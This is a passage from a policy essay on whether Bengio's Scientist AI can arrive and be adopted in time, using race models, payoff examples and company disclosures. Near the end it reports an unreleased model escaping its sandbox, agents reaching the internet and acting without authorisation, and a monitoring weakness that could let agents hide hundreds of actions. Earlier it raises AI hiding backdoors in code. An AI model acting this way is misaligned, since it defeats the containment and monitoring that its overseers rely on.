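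Some safety research is easy to check. A program can verify a formal proof, and engineers can test a data pipeline on documents whose speakers they already know. Scientist AI may benefit more from AI assistance than most safety work, because so much of what remains is engineering. AI would be less help in deciding whether the factual form keeps its meaning in subjects without verified facts, since an agent could produce a convincing but wrong answer.

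Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that using an untrusted AI to design the next generation is the most dangerous bet companies are making, because the AI could hide backdoors in code too complicated for people to check. It could do the same if it helped build the safer system. An honest Predictor could inspect the work, but someone would have to build the Predictor first. Unless companies deliberately assign a large share of their AIs that do research to safety, automating research probably helps frontier systems more than safer ones.

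### Slowing the frontier

A safer project can also gain time if other developers slow down. In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio said AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). By November he was telling CBS News that the advance towards more capable systems urgently needed to stop. He called the compute used for training the most pressing concern, and said most compute goes into creating future models instead of putting existing ones to good use.

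If the danger begins 28 ECI points above today's frontier, developers will reach it in two years at 14 points a year, or in four years at 7 points a year. The slower pace would give a safer alternative two more years to arrive, whereas eliminating a twofold overhead would save only five months. Slowing the frontier would therefore probably help a project still working on its first prototype more than reducing its overhead would.

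A slowdown helps most if it restricts dangerous training while research on alternatives continues. A limit on the size of all training runs would also stop LawZero's full-scale run, unless the rules exempted designs with strong evidence of safety. If companies stopped training for a year but kept buying chips and improving their methods, they could restart with a much larger run and recover some of the lost time.

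### Short and long forecasts

Whether the critics are right depends heavily on when AI becomes dangerous. The table is based on the assumptions that LawZero's demonstration succeeds in 2027 and that someone then pays for a full-scale model.

| When AI becomes dangerous | What could be ready |
|---|---|
| 2028 | An early guardrail and fine-tuned models without the formal guarantee |
| 2031 | A first full-scale Predictor, with little time for setbacks or for building the agent |
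| 2036 | Several generations of Predictor and perhaps a competitive agent |

If the danger comes by 2028, the critics are right that the full design would arrive too late. More money would hardly help, because most of the remaining work has to happen in sequence. LawZero's best chance to help would be a system that companies could add to their existing models, which fits its shift to shorter-term goals. Even that could come too late in Kokotajlo's scenario of extremely fast self-improvement, where 100 days decides the outcome.

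If the danger comes around 2031, a six-month delay could decide whether the system is ready, so the overhead, the fundraising and the number of failed test runs would all matter. A company that began work on the design in 2027 would have a much better chance of finishing in time than a nonprofit that had to raise the money first.

If the safer project has another ten years, the quality of its system matters more than how late it arrives. The gap between the project and its rivals also can't keep widening at the present rate for that long. If training costs kept rising 3.5 times a year, today's $830 million training run would cost more than $400 billion after five years and over $200 trillion after ten. Companies will have to slow the growth in their spending long before then, and a project with a steady budget will then fall behind more slowly.

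## Whether developers would adopt it

If a safer design exists in time, developers still have to choose it, and competition can stop them even when the extra cost is small. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

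Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is 1/*n* of the time with *n* teams. The two effects balance when

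*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is smaller.

With *μ* = 1 and two bitter rivals (*e* = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%.

The table applies their formulas to a race where *μ* = 2, meaning capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
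|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, a result that surprised the researchers. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, and a leader has a reason to cut precautions if it knows a rival is close.

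The model has no separate number for the alignment tax, because total safety always requires giving up one unit of capability. But only the ratio of *μ* to the tax matters, so halving the tax has the same effect as doubling *μ*. For two bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities, halving the tax lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%, and halving it again lowers it to 12%. Even a small tax leaves some risk, because the leader can adopt total safety only if its lead is at least as large as the tax multiplied by the enmity, and two teams are sometimes nearly level.

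The model leaves out a lot by assuming one race with one winner, in which precautions always slow a team down. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, a reader suggested that teams might need some safety just to make an AI that works in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model.

### Two companies and a small tax

A hypothetical example with two companies shows how a small tax blocks adoption. The companies share $20 billion in profit from the next generation of models. A safer design would cost each company an extra $0.2 billion. It also takes slightly longer to release, so a company that adopts it alone loses $4 billion in profit to the other. Each standard model carries a 5% chance of an accident that would cost each company $20 billion, whichever one caused it, so each standard model costs each company $1 billion on average.

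| One company's choice | Its profit if the rival uses the standard design | Its profit if the rival uses the safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design | $8 billion | $13 billion |
| Safer design | $4.8 billion | $9.8 billion |

Each company would earn $9.8 billion if both used the safer design, compared with $8 billion if both used the standard one. But whatever its rival does, each company earns $3.2 billion more by using the standard design, so neither adopts the safer one first. Safety directly costs a company only 2% of its share of the profit, and nearly all the loss comes from customers leaving.

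If the safer design cost nothing extra and lost no customers, each company would gain $1 billion by switching, whatever its rival did. A company would still switch alone if the extra cost and lost profit together came to less than the $1 billion in risk it avoids.

Making companies pay for the accidents they cause could also change their choice. The expected penalty would have to exceed $3.2 billion, so if an accident had a 5% chance of happening, the extra bill would have to exceed $64 billion. A company might go bankrupt before paying that much. If accidents were smaller but had a 50% chance of happening, an extra bill of just over $6.4 billion would be enough. Frequent, moderately expensive failures may therefore change a company's behaviour more than a small chance of an enormous one.

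A rule requiring both companies to use the safer design would raise each one's profit from $8 billion to $9.8 billion, so both would have reason to ask for it. They would have less reason to if a third company not covered by the rule could take their customers.

### If it works, why aren't companies using it?

In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin told Bengio he was a little sceptical that honest training makes models more capable, because if it did, companies would be putting more money and people into it. Bengio replied that he didn't think the companies understood his idea, because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also said they were so focused on staying in the competition that they put all their attention into small changes to the current recipe. A different recipe would take people and new code as well as money, and he thought attention was scarcer than money.

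Anthropic's finances support his point about money. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi's close reading of its filing to sell shares to the public. A $3 billion Scientist AI would use a little over 2% of that.

His first explanation is weaker now that the theory has been public since July. The more closely companies are looking, the more their inaction should count against him. Suppose you think Scientist AI has a 30% chance of working, and that companies had a 5% chance of investing in it by now if it doesn't work. If they had an 80% chance of investing in a design that works, their failure to invest lowers your 30% to about 8%. If they are so distracted that the chance was only 20%, your estimate falls only to about 27%. Bengio's account of distracted companies makes the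 second case more plausible, but that account comes from his own conversations with their staff.

Bengio also suspects that groupthink makes company researchers too optimistic about their own methods. He admits that he, like everyone, wants to feel good about his work, so the same bias could affect his confidence in Scientist AI.

Wiblin worried that the companies might be too busy to notice even very good results from LawZero. Bengio shared the concern and said the best he could do was produce enough evidence to get their attention. This is partly why he is starting with the guardrail, which companies could adopt without overhauling their systems.

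### Laggards and governments

A company that is behind its competitors risks less by trying a new design. Wiblin imagined a leading company moving 20% of its staff to a new design and falling behind its main competitor when the design failed. A company already far behind could suddenly take the lead if the design succeeded.

Suppose a leader has a 60% chance of winning, and the bet would lower this to 50% if the design fails and raise it to 90% if the design works. If the design has a 10% chance of working, the bet gives the leader a 54% chance of winning, which is worse than not trying. A laggard with a 5% chance of winning might fall to 3% if the design fails but rise to 50% if it works. The bet raises its overall chance to 7.7%, so it should take it.

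Bengio found this plausible, but neither man named a company that might do it. In the race model, when each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the fewest precautions. A lagging company desperate enough to try Scientist AI might instead release a standard model with less testing, which is quicker.

Bengio was more interested in a coalition of governments, because safety is a public good and governments bear more of the harm than companies do. In the two-company example, suppose an accident has a 5% chance of happening and would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected damage is $50 billion, of which the company choosing the design bears $1 billion. A coalition whose countries would suffer a tenth of the damage bears $5 billion. That is more than the $4.2 billion cost of being the only one to switch, so the coalition has reason to switch first.

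Wiblin thought countries such as Canada, the UK and Australia, together with the EU, would struggle to beat the leading companies with the same methods but might have a chance with a different one. Bengio added that a more reliable technology would give these countries something to trade in negotiations. Wiblin also pointed out that a coalition could oppress the rest of the world, or that one member could seize control of it. In response, Bengio proposed starting with democracies, under a verifiable treaty that prevents any one government from taking over.

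Canada and Germany's support for LawZero is a small version of this idea. Bengio wrote in an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more. But political support is uneven. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that on 14 September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Two days later, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the largest AI companies to discuss how to support their efforts to slow down.

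### Improving current methods first

According to Wiblin, most people entering technical AI safety have chosen to improve the methods companies already use, reasoning that cutting the risk of disaster from 50% to 10% does more good than eliminating the remaining 10%. Bengio answered that eliminating the remaining risk is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale. Wiblin replied that he was talking about expected value, and by that measure he is right, because cutting the risk by 40 percentage points prevents more expected harm than cutting it by 10.

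Funders should consider what additional money would achieve, since companies will make many of the obvious improvements anyway. Suppose another $1 billion spent on current methods would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, while $100 million spent on a new design has a 5% chance of removing the last 10 points. The new design would then lower the risk by half a point on average for a tenth of the money, which is five times the reduction per dollar. If its chance of success were only 1%, the two would be equally good value. Bengio's case for funding both can therefore hold even if Scientist AI is unlikely to work, but only if its chance of success is more than tiny.

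The value of a safer method also depends on whether the remaining 10% is a one-time risk or recurs with each generation of models. If it recurred, the total risk after five generations would be 41%, and a method that nearly eliminated it would be worth far more than Wiblin's comparison suggests. Bengio wants about 99.999% confidence that a superintelligent system won't deceive people. Wiblin guesses that Anthropic's current approach is more likely than not to prevent a loss of control, but he doesn't consider that good enough either.

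In April, Bengio said the two approaches weren't mutually exclusive. By October he was urging people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. In his letter, he accepted that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources. But he argued that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. In November he told CBS News that even safety researchers at the companies are in some ways contributing to the danger.

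Moving researchers from current methods to another approach is harder to reconcile with funding both. Governments and donors can pay for two approaches at once, but a researcher can work on only one, and current methods would improve more slowly if many researchers left.

### What unsafe systems cost in 2026

Unsafe systems disrupted OpenAI's work in 2026. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after an offline agent reached a public chatbot. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with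 internet blocked* (2026) reports that the second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, though it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

These losses look too small to make a company change its training method. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so an 11-day pause amounts to 0.4 points. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If a company of that size lost a tenth of its revenue during the pause, it would lose about $200 million. In the two-company example, the safer design would be worth choosing only if there were 16 such pauses in one generation of models. Lawsuits or lost customers could add much more to the cost, and OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

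OpenAI's response also fits what Bengio said about small changes to the current recipe. It barred models in training from the internet, had teams of agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every such weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. These measures were sensible and much quicker than inventing a new kind of model, but while they make the current kind easier to contain, they don't make it more honest.

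Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. It replaced its pledge to halt development if its models became more capable than it could control with nonbinding roadmaps. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which is how the leader in the race model behaves.

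Anthropic followed the same reasoning in its share filing in the autumn. On Zvi's reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors other companies may not adopt similar safety measures.

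Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes another passage, in which Anthropic said that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its own business. This is the shared loss in the two-company example, and it gives Anthropic a reason to want safer rivals but only a weak reason to accept a disadvantage alone.

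These statements are limited evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because companies going public list every risk that might matter in court. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says long lists are common. Anthropic's removal of the pledge is better evidence, since nobody required the company to make that change for investors.

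Companies may also exaggerate how much a small disadvantage would hurt them. Zvi thinks Anthropic's models fell behind in practical quality in the third quarter, when people disliked several of its releases and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months, though that was slow by its standards. The market is growing so quickly that a company can probably stay competitive for a while despite a modest alignment tax, at least if it already has many customers.

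### Buyers who need reliability

Wiblin suggested that banks and armed forces might buy a less capable system if it were less likely to do something disastrous. Bengio agreed and expects the early versions of Scientist AI to go to such buyers. Neither gave an example of a buyer that had already made this choice.

A safer system can be more profitable to use even if it completes fewer tasks. Suppose a frontier agent completes 95% of a bank's tasks, each worth $50, and makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 tasks. A safer agent completes 90% and makes such an error once in a million tasks. Before counting errors, the frontier agent earns the bank $2.50 more per task. If an error costs more than about $25,000, the safer agent is the more profitable choice. If an error costs $1 million, the frontier agent's errors cost an average of $100 per task, twice what a task is worth.

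The bank has to believe those error rates, though. It would need about 30,000 tasks without a disaster to be 95% confident that an agent's rate was below one in 10,000, and about 3 million to be as confident that it was below one in a million. A sound theoretical guarantee would help, because testing for very rare failures is expensive. But the guarantee covers harm that a model causes through hidden goals, while a bank may worry more about ordinary mistakes, which even an honest model can make.

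Armed forces may be less willing to buy safer AI than Wiblin suggests. They want weapons and defences that don't malfunction, but they also face opponents who may be using the most capable model available. A bank's cybersecurity team has the same problem. Demand for reliability is probably strongest where errors are serious and nobody is attacking, such as in checking payments or keeping medical records. Sales to these customers could sustain a safer product while it improves, but they wouldn't stop other companies from building unsafe frontier models.

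### Making regulation easier

The two-company example supports Bengio's claim that a safe, competitive design would make regulation easier. If no safe design existed, a rule requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban, and each company would lose its $8 billion. With the safer design, the same rule would raise each company's profit to $9.8 billion. Companies would have much less reason to fight it, and a government would no longer have to choose between safety and a domestic AI industry. Bengio thinks rules would still be necessary because some developers would use the dangerous method anyway.

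This argument is persuasive for a single country, but less so internationally. If the two competitors are countries rather than companies, each still gains by allowing the standard design unless the tax is very small or a treaty binds both. Inspectors would also have trouble enforcing the rule, because the guarantee for Scientist AI depends on how developers trained it, including whether they started from random weights and never rewarded a prediction for its consequences. Inspectors can't establish either by testing the finished model, so they would need reliable records of the training. Bengio wants more research on ways for countries that don't trust each other to verify such things.

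A working design would make regulation easier, but companies have little reason to pay for one until regulation or liability makes unsafe models more expensive. In his October letter, Bengio wrote that he doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies are asking for it. Public money could pay for a demonstration before any rule requires one.
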